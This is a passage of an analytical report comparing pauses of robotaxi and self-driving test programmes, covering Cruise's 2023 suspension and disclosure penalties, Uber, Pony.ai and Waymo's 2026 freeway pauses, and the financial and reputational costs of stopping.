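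The suspension covered Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but not its permit for testing with a safety driver. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set end date, and the department would reinstate the permits only once Cruise had met its requirements. Cruise had to provide an analysis of the crash, evidence that it had tested its fixes, and an explanation of why it hadn't shared complete footage from the start. Repairing the software alone would therefore not restore the permits.

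Cruise first paused driverless operations in San Francisco, where it had little choice (ITS International, *Cruise 'pauses' driverless operations in San Francisco*, 2023). By 27 October it had extended the pause to Austin, Houston and Phoenix, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. It told NHTSA that no new incident on the road had led to the decision.

The nationwide pause was therefore a forced suspension in California and a voluntary pause in Texas and Arizona. By Hull and Welch's figures, the DMV's order had already stopped two-thirds of the cars, so Cruise itself chose to stop only the remaining third, three days after the order and with a federal investigation open. Calling this "proactive" was generous, especially as Vogt had turned down a pause on 3 October, when Cruise was still free to operate in all its markets.

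Cruise later went further than any regulator had required. On 27 October it still planned to keep testing with safety drivers, but in January it reported that it had also paused supervised and manual driving nationwide. California's order allowed both, so this was the most clearly voluntary part of the stop, and it meant giving up road data that Cruise could legally have collected. Cruise continued testing in simulation and on closed courses, and used the results to retrain its software.

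On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering the driving systems of 950 vehicles. It had developed a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October, and it promised to install the update before resuming driverless service, which gave the pause one concrete condition for ending. The other stated aim, rebuilding trust, had no measure of success and nobody to judge it. Cruise had the repair within a month of the crash, so the pause that Vogt and West had turned down might have been fairly short if it had lasted only until the repair was ready.

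### What the investigators found

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and called the DMV's suspension a "self-inflicted wound". No single person was in charge of telling the authorities what had happened, and some employees who briefed officials had not watched the full video first.

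But the lawyers did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. They pointed out that Cruise had given NHTSA the full video the same day and had discussed the dragging openly with city officials. Hiding it from the DMV would have made little sense, since the agencies were likely to talk to one another. The DMV did learn of the second movement from another agency.

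This is a reasonable argument, but Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. The firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Koopman advised readers to assume that both reports presented Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company was trying to regain its regulators' trust.

The written crash reports are harder to excuse than the meetings, because a bad internet connection can't explain what they left out. Cruise had to describe to NHTSA what happened before, during and after the crash, but neither its one-day report nor its ten-day report, filed on 11 October, mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed much of this to a paralegal working with little supervision. Koopman noted that, according to the firm's own evidence, a deputy general counsel and the communications director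 had approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging.

Much of Cruise's leadership had left by the time Quinn Emanuel finished its investigation. Vogt was gone, as were the chief product officer and the head of communications. Nine more people left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. On 14 December Cruise announced that it would cut 24% of its workforce. GM sent in experienced managers, and Cruise created the post of chief safety officer.

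### Three penalties for disclosure

Three authorities fined Cruise in 2024, each for what it had failed to disclose:

| Authority | Date | Amount | Conduct punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of the one-day and ten-day crash reports |
| Justice Department | November | $500,000 | Giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation |

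The CPUC's dispute with Cruise began with a phone call on 3 October, in which a Cruise employee did not mention the dragging. The employee said he had offered to show the video, but the CPUC analyst on the call denied this in a sworn statement. In December 2023 the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and for misleading the public about its dealings with the commission. Cruise had written in a blog post that it "proactively shared information" with regulators.

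Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A CPUC judge asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and Cruise eventually agreed to that amount, which Claims Journal (2024) reported was the maximum allowable penalty. SFist's *Cruise fined $112,500 by CPUC over pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reported that the state rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise had paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement.

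Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise agreed to pay a fine and accept at least two years of closer oversight. Every 90 days it had to report how many vehicles it had operated in each zip code, how far they had driven and whether they had a safety driver. Ordinary federal crash reports do not include this information, which would have let NHTSA check whether Cruise had actually paused if it said it had. Cruise also had to report the safety benchmarks it would need to meet to expand, and any that would require it to cut back. This came close to promising in advance to pause, although Cruise would have set most of the benchmarks itself.

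In the most serious case, brought by the Justice Department, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise paid the fine, cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme. The admission makes confusion a much less convincing explanation for the written report. It does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's account of the meetings, and prosecutors agreed that technical problems had interrupted the video shown there.

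Cruise's later openness probably helped it. When prosecutors agreed to defer the case, they gave the company credit for publishing the investigation's findings, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available.

The fines totaled about $2.1 million, less than half of what Cruise lost on an average day in the third quarter of 2024. They would hardly have deterred a company of this size. The suspension was a far heavier penalty, because it kept Cruise out of its largest market for as long as the DMV was unsatisfied.

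### The staged return

Cruise announced on 9 April 2024 that it would resume manual driving in Phoenix to map the roads. On 13 May Cruise announced that its cars would start driving themselves there again, with safety drivers. By 11 June it was also testing with safety drivers in Dallas and driving manually in Houston. GM disclosed limited driverless testing in Houston on 22 October. The following table counts the days from 27 October 2023, when Cruise's nationwide pause was in place:

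| Stage | Date | Days since 27 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving in Phoenix | 9 April 2024 | 165 |
| Supervised driving in Phoenix | 13 May 2024 | 199 |
| Supervised driving in Dallas, manual driving in Houston | By 11 June 2024 | 228 at most |
| Limited driverless testing in Houston | By 22 October 2024 | 361 at most |
| Paid driverless service | Never; GM ended funding on 10 December 2024 | 410 |

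The count is slightly longer than the time Cruise went without manual and supervised driving, because the company stopped those later than its driverless cars. Even by that count, Cruise returned to supervised driving faster than Uber, which took 276 days.

The driverless tests in Houston were a smaller step than the name suggests, because Cruise had only moved its safety staff from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, where they could still stop the car (Mathews, 2024, *GM's Cruise has removed humans from the driver's seat*). Before the pause, Cruise's driverless cars had carried passengers with no employee on board.

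Cruise largely judged for itself when to move from one stage to the next. It said it would expand from Phoenix into the suburbs according to "predetermined safety benchmarks", but did not disclose them in its announcement. Phoenix had looser rules, wider streets and less traffic than San Francisco. Koopman thought it was a sensibly conservative place to restart, according to Fortune's *GM-owned robot taxis will be on the roads again* (2024).

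GM ended Cruise's return seven weeks after disclosing the Houston tests. GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and combine Cruise's engineers with its own to develop driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving personal cars. It blamed an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" and the time and money needed to expand the business, according to ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024).

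### Did the pause or the concealment ruin Cruise?

Cruise's experience could be read as a warning against pausing. The company took all its cars off the road, replaced its leaders and resumed driving in stages, while Waymo pulled ahead. Its owner, General Motors, then stopped funding the robotaxi work, partly because of the competition. A year without fares or driverless test miles must have made it harder for Cruise to catch up.

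But the voluntary part of the pause probably caused little of the damage to Cruise. If Cruise had kept driving in Texas and Arizona, it would still have lost its service in San Francisco, where most of its cars were. It would also have been under federal investigation while running a smaller service, using cars with a known defect until the repair was ready. Another serious crash in those weeks could have closed the company sooner.

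According to Koopman, poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. There is good evidence for this. The DMV already had the full video on 16 October, and that evening one of its officials told a Cruise employee that the department wanted to close out the incident before turning to Cruise's plans to expand. This is the employee's account and may be too hopeful, but it suggests that the crash alone had not yet turned the department against Cruise. Eight days later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, citing the missing footage as one of its main complaints.

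Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid. The DMV also considered the cars unsafe, and it might have suspended the permits that week if it had understood on 3 October that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But a candid Cruise could have worked on the repair with a regulator that trusted its account of the crash. It would have had fewer questions to answer and probably would not have faced a criminal case.

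Concealment is a weaker explanation for GM's decision in December 2024 to wind down its robotaxi operations. By then Cruise had new leaders, had settled with all three authorities, and was testing in three cities. GM also had reasons to leave even before the crash, since Cruise had lost $791 million in the quarter that ended two days earlier. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* (2024) described the business as costly and damaging to the company's reputation. Most likely, Cruise lost its permits and much of its credibility because of the concealment, and GM was unwilling to keep paying for the long recovery that followed.

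Cruise's pause would have been much more credible if Vogt had accepted his engineers' proposal on 3 October and told every regulator about the dragging. Koopman recommends this kind of stand-down after any major crash, partly because it gives a company more credibility with regulators. Stopping early would not have guaranteed leniency, since Arizona suspended Uber a week after Uber had stopped by itself. But the DMV would have seen Cruise give up revenue before anyone forced it to, and for a reason the department could check. By 27 October, the DMV had learned that Cruise would keep driving until ordered to stop and could not be relied on to volunteer bad news.

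## Shorter and partial pauses, and firms that kept driving

The pauses at Uber and Cruise were not typical. Each company stopped after one of its cars killed or badly injured someone, and took months to return. Other companies have paused for a few days, or kept most of their cars running while they fixed a single fault. Some paused in March 2018 because of Uber's crash, although their own cars had not hit anyone.

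### Stopping after someone else's crash

Toyota stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads within three days of Elaine Herzberg's death. AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests* (2018) reported that the halt covered Japan, California and Michigan. Toyota said it paused because the crash "may have an emotional effect on our test drivers", according to Quartz's *Despite Uber’s fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*. Cowan reported in *Toyota's Plano-based CEO talks self-driving cars* (2018) that Jim Lentz, who ran Toyota in North America, later said doubts about the technology had not prompted the decision.

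Toyota's explanation is plausible, since the safety of supervised testing depends on the driver, and a shaken driver might intervene too late or too often. It was also convenient, because Toyota had been discussing a partnership with Uber, and this explanation let it stop without criticizing either company's cars. But it gave outsiders no way to judge when the pause should end, because only Toyota could tell whether its drivers had recovered.

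Hawkins reported in *Toyota will test self-driving car ‘edge cases’ at new proving ground* that in early May Toyota was still off public roads and expected to return within weeks. It was also planning a 60-acre site in Michigan for tests too dangerous for public roads. The date of its return is unclear.

The chipmaker Nvidia, one of Uber's suppliers, also took its self-driving test cars off public roads. It said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that it wanted "to learn from the Uber incident" and that its manually driven cars would continue to collect data. According to AnandTech, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had stopped "a day or two" after news of the crash came out, so the pause was already about a week old when Reuters broke the news on 27 March. Uber's car had not been using Nvidia's self-driving platform, so Nvidia had no obvious defect to repair.

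Nvidia gave up very little by stopping. Its most recent filing with the California DMV listed two test vehicles and 505 miles of autonomous driving, according to FenderBender's *Nvidia Releases Safety Report to NHTSA*. Nvidia's safety report, published that October, included few details about road testing, and it is unclear when the tests resumed.

Boston's transport commissioner, Gina Fiandaca, told Quartz that her department had paused tests by two startups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, and would review their safety procedures with them. CleanTechnica's *NuTonomy Restarts Self-Driving Vehicle Testing In Boston Following Pause* (2018) reported that nuTonomy had resumed testing by 29 March, 11 days after the crash, and that the city had apparently requested the pause. If the city only requested it, the pause was voluntary, though a startup that depends on a city's goodwill can hardly refuse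 such a request.

### The firms that carried on

Most of the industry kept testing. Ford told Quartz it would continue, and GM confirmed it still planned to launch a car without a steering wheel in 2019. BMW expressed sympathy but told reporters the crash would not affect its self-driving project. Waymo was already carrying members of the public around the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Quartz could not immediately reach Waymo for comment.

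These companies said little publicly to justify continuing. The best argument for doing so was that the crash had exposed faults in Uber's programme rather than in self-driving cars generally. CleanTechnica took this view within two weeks, and the NTSB's later findings about Uber's software and one-person crews gave it a good deal of support.

But nobody outside Uber could have known most of this in March 2018. A company that kept driving took the risk that it shared Uber's weaknesses. It could have spent a few days checking how its software handled people crossing outside a crosswalk, and whether its safety drivers were watching the road. nuTonomy's short stop suggests that such a check need not have delayed a company much.

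Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, made a broader argument against stopping in a 2016 interview with Quartz. He said that cars kill about 30,000 people a year in the United States, and that self-driving software would eventually cause some deaths too, but that society would lose a "drastic average reduction" in deaths if it stopped using the software for that reason. This is a good argument against abandoning software that is already safer than human drivers. It is much weaker against pausing tests of unfinished software for a few weeks, and Toyota itself paused its tests.

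The companies that kept testing in California expanded quickly despite the crash. In the reporting period that included it, Waymo's autonomous test miles in the state rose from 352,544 to 1,255,997, and Cruise's from 129,764 to 447,621 (Bigelow 2019, *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California*). They didn't necessarily gain from other companies' pauses, since Nvidia had barely tested in the state and Waymo and Cruise would probably have expanded anyway.

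### Pony.ai's one-day repair and long suspension

Pony.ai, a startup operating in the United States and China, lost its permission to test without a driver after a much less serious crash than Uber's or Cruise's. On 28 October 2021, one of its self-driving cars hit a street sign on a median in Fremont, California. The crash injured nobody and involved no other vehicle.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), Pony.ai attributed the crash to a diagnostic check that misread tiny rounding errors as a mismatch in the car's location data. The check shut down the self-driving system while the car was moving, and the car hit the sign less than two and a half seconds later. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected cars the next day.

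On 19 November, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit. It was the first time California had suspended such a permit, according to Insurance Journal's *California Halts Pony.Ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). The DMV did not disclose the suspension until 13 December, and even then it was unclear what about the crash had led to it. Slow reporting may have contributed. Federal documents indicate that Pony.ai did not tell NHTSA about the crash until 12 November, according to Audacy's *Bay Area self-driving car company crash report under federal investigation*, though that delay would have been a matter for NHTSA rather than the DMV.

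Pony.ai could still test with safety drivers, who had supervised most of its testing, according to Claims Journal's *California Halts Pony.ai’s Driverless Testing Permit After Accident* (2021). Automotive Fleet reported that the company also suspended its testing programme for a detailed review. The evidence for a voluntary pause is weak, because it is unclear whether the company did this before or after the DMV's order, and Pony.ai did not mention it in its own chronology of events.

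In 2022 the DMV stopped Pony.ai's supervised testing as well, because of concerns about the driving records of three of the company's 71 safety drivers, according to The Robot Report. By the end of the year the DMV had let Pony.ai test again, but only with a safety driver, as described in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The company has since moved its operations out of California.

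Pony.ai repaired its software within a day, but a year later it still couldn't test without a driver. The DMV may have wanted evidence that the company would catch similar mistakes before they reached the road, which would be reasonable but would take longer than the repair. There was no public condition for lifting the suspension, so outsiders could not tell whether Pony.ai was failing to meet the DMV's demands or had stopped trying.

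The DMV's limited powers may also have made its response harsher. Under the 2018 regulations, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead. The April 2026 rules let the department impose such limits, including on the types of road a company may use. It used that power against Waymo within seven months.

### Waymo leaves the freeways, spring 2026

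Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Waymo recorded five more such incidents in Phoenix on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its cars' response to closures. Waymo does not appear to have announced these restrictions, but it described them later in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

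On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and fixed the root causes.

Waymo confirmed on 21 May that it had paused freeway service. It told FOX Business that it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings" into its software and expected to resume soon (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). It cited no specific incident (SFist, 2026). That same week, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars had been driving into flooded areas.

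Waymo described such pauses as "proactive decisions", according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. Cruise had also used the word "proactive" in 2023, but the word fits Waymo's pause much better. Waymo stopped within a day, before any of these incidents had led to a reported injury, and mentioned no order from a regulator in its filing. However, in November the DMV referred to a "prior restriction" that followed the May incidents, and it is unclear whether the DMV or Waymo had imposed it. If the DMV had, the pause was less voluntary than Waymo's account suggests.

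On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update that made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

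The return took place in stages:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates begin | 16 June | 28 |
| Freeway driving begins to resume | 25 June | 37 |
| All affected cars have the update | 29 June | 41 |
| Public freeway rides return, in Phoenix only | 29 July | 71 |

Waymo therefore drove on freeways for about a month before it offered freeway rides to the public again. Even then, passengers had to join an "interest list" and wait for approval, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo returned carefully, but it alone judged whether it had fixed the root causes.

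### California's freeway ban, November 2026

The repair was inadequate. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video of the encounter circulated widely.

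On 11 November the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order bars the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite the corrective steps taken after May, as reported in Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order became public on 17 November.

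California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo chose to extend the stop to its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, so the stop did not affect the other eight. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

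Like Cruise's stop in 2023, this was a forced suspension in California and a voluntary pause elsewhere. The voluntary pause made sense, since a car that misreads a closure in Burlingame could do the same in Phoenix. But Waymo doesn't seem to have stopped freeway driving between 5 November and the DMV's order six days later, though in May it had stopped within a day of a similar failure. The November incident involved fewer cars, but it was evidence that the repair had not worked, which was arguably a stronger reason to stop.

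Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. It also says its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million autonomous miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software.

The overall record also has little bearing on this fault. Cruise's leaders had used a similar argument when they declined to ground their cars the day after the San Francisco crash. A fleet can be very safe on average and still be dangerous in one uncommon situation, such as a closed lane with people working in it. Pausing only freeway driving is a sensible response because it removes the known danger and keeps a service that may well be safer than human driving.

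Before Waymo can return, the DMV requires it to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The department will review the evidence but has given no timetable. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had lifted the restriction.

An outside judge is a clear improvement on the arrangement in May. NHTSA has also begun to look more closely at whether Waymo's fixes work. In November it opened an investigation into another Waymo software fix, which was supposed to stop the company's cars from passing stopped school buses, as Dnistran reported in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*.

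The DMV has no say over the voluntary part of the pause, so Waymo could return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin at any time. If it returns before satisfying the DMV, the voluntary pause will look like a response to a week of bad publicity. If it waits, it will be giving up rides it could legally sell, which would be good evidence that the pause is durable.

### The cases compared

The table compares these pauses with those of Uber and Cruise. The last column gives the condition for resuming, as publicly known when each pause began or first became public.

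| Case | Trigger | Who moved first | Scope | Length | Public resumption condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2017 | Another driver hit a test car | Uber | Self-driving in three cities | A weekend | None |
| Uber, March 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian | Uber; Arizona a week later | All self-driving tests | 4 months to manual driving, 9 to supervised | None |
| Toyota, March 2018 | Uber's crash | Toyota | Self-driving tests on public roads | At least 6 weeks | None |
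| Nvidia, March 2018 | Uber's crash | Nvidia | Self-driving tests on public roads | Unknown | None |
| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, March 2018 | Uber's crash | City of Boston | Tests in Boston | 11 days at most for nuTonomy | Safety review with the city |
| Pony.ai, November 2021 | Car hit a street sign | DMV | Driverless tests in California | More than a year | None |
| Pony.ai, 2022 | Safety drivers' records | DMV | Supervised tests in California | Less than a year | Unclear |
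| Cruise, August 2023 | Blocked traffic, fire truck collision | DMV | Half the fleet | 2 months, then full suspension | Unclear |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Car dragged a pedestrian; poor disclosure | DMV; Cruise extended it | Driverless cars, later all driving | 5 months to manual driving, 7 to supervised; paid service never returned | DMV's list of requirements |
| Waymo, April 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway zones | Waymo | Some freeway driving | Probably under a month | Better response to closures, published only afterwards |
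| Waymo, May 2026 (floods) | Extreme weather, cars in flooded areas | Waymo | All service in four cities | Unknown | None |
| Waymo, May 2026 (freeways) | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Waymo, as far as is known | Freeway driving | 37 days to freeway driving, 71 to public rides | Software improvements, with no test named |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Further freeway incidents | DMV; Waymo extended it | Driverless freeway driving | Continuing in early December | DMV must be satisfied about named hazards |

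Companies acted first in seven of these 13 cases and public authorities in six. The stops that authorities began mostly lasted longer. One likely reason is that companies tend to resume once they have made a repair, while regulators may also want to know why cars with the fault were on the road. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began installing its update in June. Pony.ai had a repair ready within a day and Cruise within a month, but neither had its driverless permission back a year later.

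There are exceptions in both directions. Boston let nuTonomy return within days, while Uber waited nine months to resume self-driving tests in Pittsburgh, apparently without being ordered to wait. The incidents also differed greatly in severity, so we shouldn't attribute the whole difference in the length of pauses to whether the company or the government acted first.

The length of a pause has no obvious relationship with its scope. Narrow pauses should be easier to sustain because they cost less, and Pony.ai's suspension, which did not affect its supervised testing, was among the longest. But Uber's two pauses had almost the same scope, and one lasted a weekend while the other lasted nine months. The harm done in each crash better explains that difference. A pause can also last longer in some places than in others. Uber resumed self-driving tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018 but did not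 get a new California permit, described in Silicon UK's *Uber To Relaunch Self-Driving Vehicle Tests In California*, until 2020.

The clearest pattern is that companies that paused before a regulator acted never published a condition for resuming that was specific enough for outsiders to check. The public knew the condition in any detail from the outset in only two cases, and the DMV had set it both times. Some of the companies that paused first may have had strict internal conditions, as Waymo's committee did in a general form. But a pause with a private condition can end early without anyone noticing, so it is very hard to show that it was durable.

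These patterns come from a biased sample, because it leaves out pauses that nobody announced or reported. The known cases suggest that there are many. Waymo's April restrictions became public only because the company later had to file a recall report, and Nvidia's pause had lasted about a week before Reuters found out. Even official orders can take time to become public. The DMV's suspension of Pony.ai took 24 days, and its order to Waymo took six.

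Most of the pauses missing from the table were probably short and voluntary, and many will have followed faults that a company found before anyone was hurt. The table therefore makes pauses look longer, and more often prompted by crashes or regulators, than they are. It also leaves out nearly all the times a company considered pausing and decided against it. Cruise's decision not to pause on 3 October 2023 is public only because its lawyers later investigated the company and Cruise published their findings.

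## What stopping cost: money, market position and public trust

Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit less than two years after its cars returned to public roads. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after the San Francisco crash. It is hard to tell how much the pauses contributed to either outcome, because a car from each company had also killed or badly injured someone. A serious crash brings investigations, recalls, settlements and frightened customers whether or not the company stops driving.

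A company that pauses after an incident would have suffered some of its losses even if it had kept driving wherever that was still legal. The pause caused only the losses beyond those, and only comparisons can separate them from the losses caused by the incident.

Companies that paused without having had a crash themselves are a poor comparison because they had little to lose. Toyota and Nvidia stopped testing in March 2018 after Uber's crash, but neither was selling robotaxi rides, and Nvidia had reported only about 500 autonomous miles in California.

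Companies that kept driving after crashes had much milder crashes than those that paused. GM told California regulators in autumn 2017 that its self-driving cars had been in six crashes (Insurance Journal, 2018), and Cruise more than tripled its test miles in the state the next year. Waymo recalled its software in December 2023 after two of its cars hit a pickup truck under tow. By the following May, federal regulators were investigating 22 other incidents, including collisions with gates and parked cars, according to *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business* (Meyer, 2024). Waymo kept its service running and doubled its weekly rides that summer. This shows that a company can survive minor crashes without pausing, but these crashes were far less serious than one in which a car drags a pedestrian.

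### Uber's unit gained investors, then lost half its value

In April 2019, four months after Uber restarted its tests, three investors agreed to put $1 billion into its self-driving unit. Toyota and the car parts maker Denso promised $667 million and SoftBank's Vision Fund $333 million, according to Toyota (2019). The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, including the new money, according to Debevoise (2019), the law firm that advised Toyota. Uber was still testing only on its one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, but the investors evidently didn't think the nine-month pause had ruined the programme.

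The investors might have paid more for their stake in Uber's self-driving unit if Uber had never stopped testing, but there is no valuation from just before the crash to compare with. Toyota was also not a neutral judge of the unit's worth. It described the deal as an expansion of an existing partnership, and Uber recorded $25 million of revenue from the collaboration in the last quarter of 2019.

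When Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora in December 2020, Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put the unit's value at about $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019. That estimate may be too high. Uber received 26% of Aurora, and the unit's employees and outside investors received 14%. Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the deal valued all of Aurora at $10 billion, which makes the combined 40% stake worth $4 billion. But Uber also paid Aurora $400 million in cash, so the unit accounted for about $3.6 billion, or half its 2019 valuation.

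The unit lost that value while its cars were back on the road. The pause may still have contributed, since a programme that had lost nine months and then restarted on a one-mile loop had less to show a buyer in 2020. But Associated Press (2020) linked the sale to the pandemic, which had cut deeply into Uber's revenue. Uber also disposed of its flying taxi division that week, which had not had a fatal crash or a long safety pause. This suggests that Uber was shedding expensive long-term projects in general.

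### Cruise was already losing money

Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, Smart Cities Dive reported. It was already losing money about that quickly before the crash, while its service was expanding. Its loss in the quarter before the crash was $732 million, an annual rate of about $2.9 billion. After the pause, in January 2024, GM cut its investment in Cruise by $1 billion, according to WardsAuto. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that Cruise's "foundational technology is sound" but that Cruise would expand more deliberately.

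GM took a $0.5 billion charge when it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 (GM, 2025). In the same quarter, it took about $4 billion in charges on its Chinese joint ventures. IoT World Today reported that Barra expected the Cruise decision to save about $1 billion a year, and estimated that GM had spent $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016. GM had spent most of that $10 billion before the crash, and it bought engineers and technology that GM kept, so the total shouldn't be read as the price of Cruise's failure.

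A robotaxi company that loses money on its service may not lose much cash by suspending it. This is probably still true of Waymo. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A pause mainly harms such a company by delaying the day when fares might cover its engineers' salaries, which it keeps paying in the meantime.

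GM was unwilling to fund that delay indefinitely, and a shorter absence might have kept it in the business. But companies also leave the business without having paused. Apple abandoned its self-driving car in February 2024, according to Meyer, after years of expensive work that never reached testing without a safety driver.

### Share prices are little help

Economists often measure the cost of bad news with an event study, which compares a share price's movement around the news with the movement expected from the wider market. Stephan's *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* applies this method to 201 American car recalls between 1980 and 2016. The average effect was statistically insignificant within both two and five days of the announcement. The thesis covers routine recalls, so it reveals little about a crash that threatens a whole self-driving programme.

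The same method would be hard to apply to the pauses at Uber, Cruise and Waymo. Uber had no publicly traded shares in March 2018. Cruise was a small part of GM, which had revenue of $171.8 billion in 2023. When GM announced its results in January 2024, its shares rose despite Cruise's troubles, because investors liked its profit forecast and plans to return cash to them.

Waymo's effect on its parent's share price is even harder to detect. Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo, brings in about 0.29% of Alphabet's revenue. On 29 October 2026 Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value, nearly four times Waymo's valuation of $126 billion, and analysts blamed the search business. Movements of that size could hide the effect of even a disastrous pause at Waymo.

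Private investors' decisions are clearer evidence because their money goes into the self-driving business itself. Waymo closed its first debt financing, a $5 billion loan, in October 2026, about three months after it began restoring public freeway rides. The lenders knew about the pause and lent anyway, but California had not yet banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### One company's crash and everyone's reputation

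The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organization, repeatedly asked people whether they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car:

| AAA survey | Too afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Published March 2019 | 71% |

The first three figures come from Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, and the last from the Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019). If AAA surveyed about 1,000 people each time, as national polls commonly do, the margin of error on the change between two surveys would be about four percentage points. The ten-point rise after the Tempe crash would then be too large to attribute to chance, but the small fall the following year could easily be chance.

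Uber's crash was probably the main cause of the rise, but not the only one. The driver of a Tesla Model X also died in a crash in March 2018, and Tesla's driver assistance is easy to confuse with a self-driving system. The December figure may have been unusually low, since even after both deaths fewer people were afraid than in early 2017. The rise was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64% (The Drive, *Most Americans Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars, AAA Says*).

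A 2018 survey of adult internet users by Brookings, a research institute, also found widespread reluctance, with 21% inclined to ride in a self-driving car and 61% not. Brookings thought support had slipped a little from earlier surveys. But one of those was a Gallup survey of 3,297 adults by post, so some of the difference may come from the different survey methods.

AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so the rise in fear suggests that Uber's crash also damaged the reputation of uninvolved companies. Greg Brannon, AAA's engineering director, likewise concluded that any incident with an autonomous vehicle is likely to shake consumers' trust. But AAA did not compare companies, so fear of Uber may have risen much more than fear of Waymo.

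If a crash frightens people away from all robotaxis, rivals can't simply take the customers of the company that stopped. They even have some reason to want the company to stop, because another crash would hurt them too.

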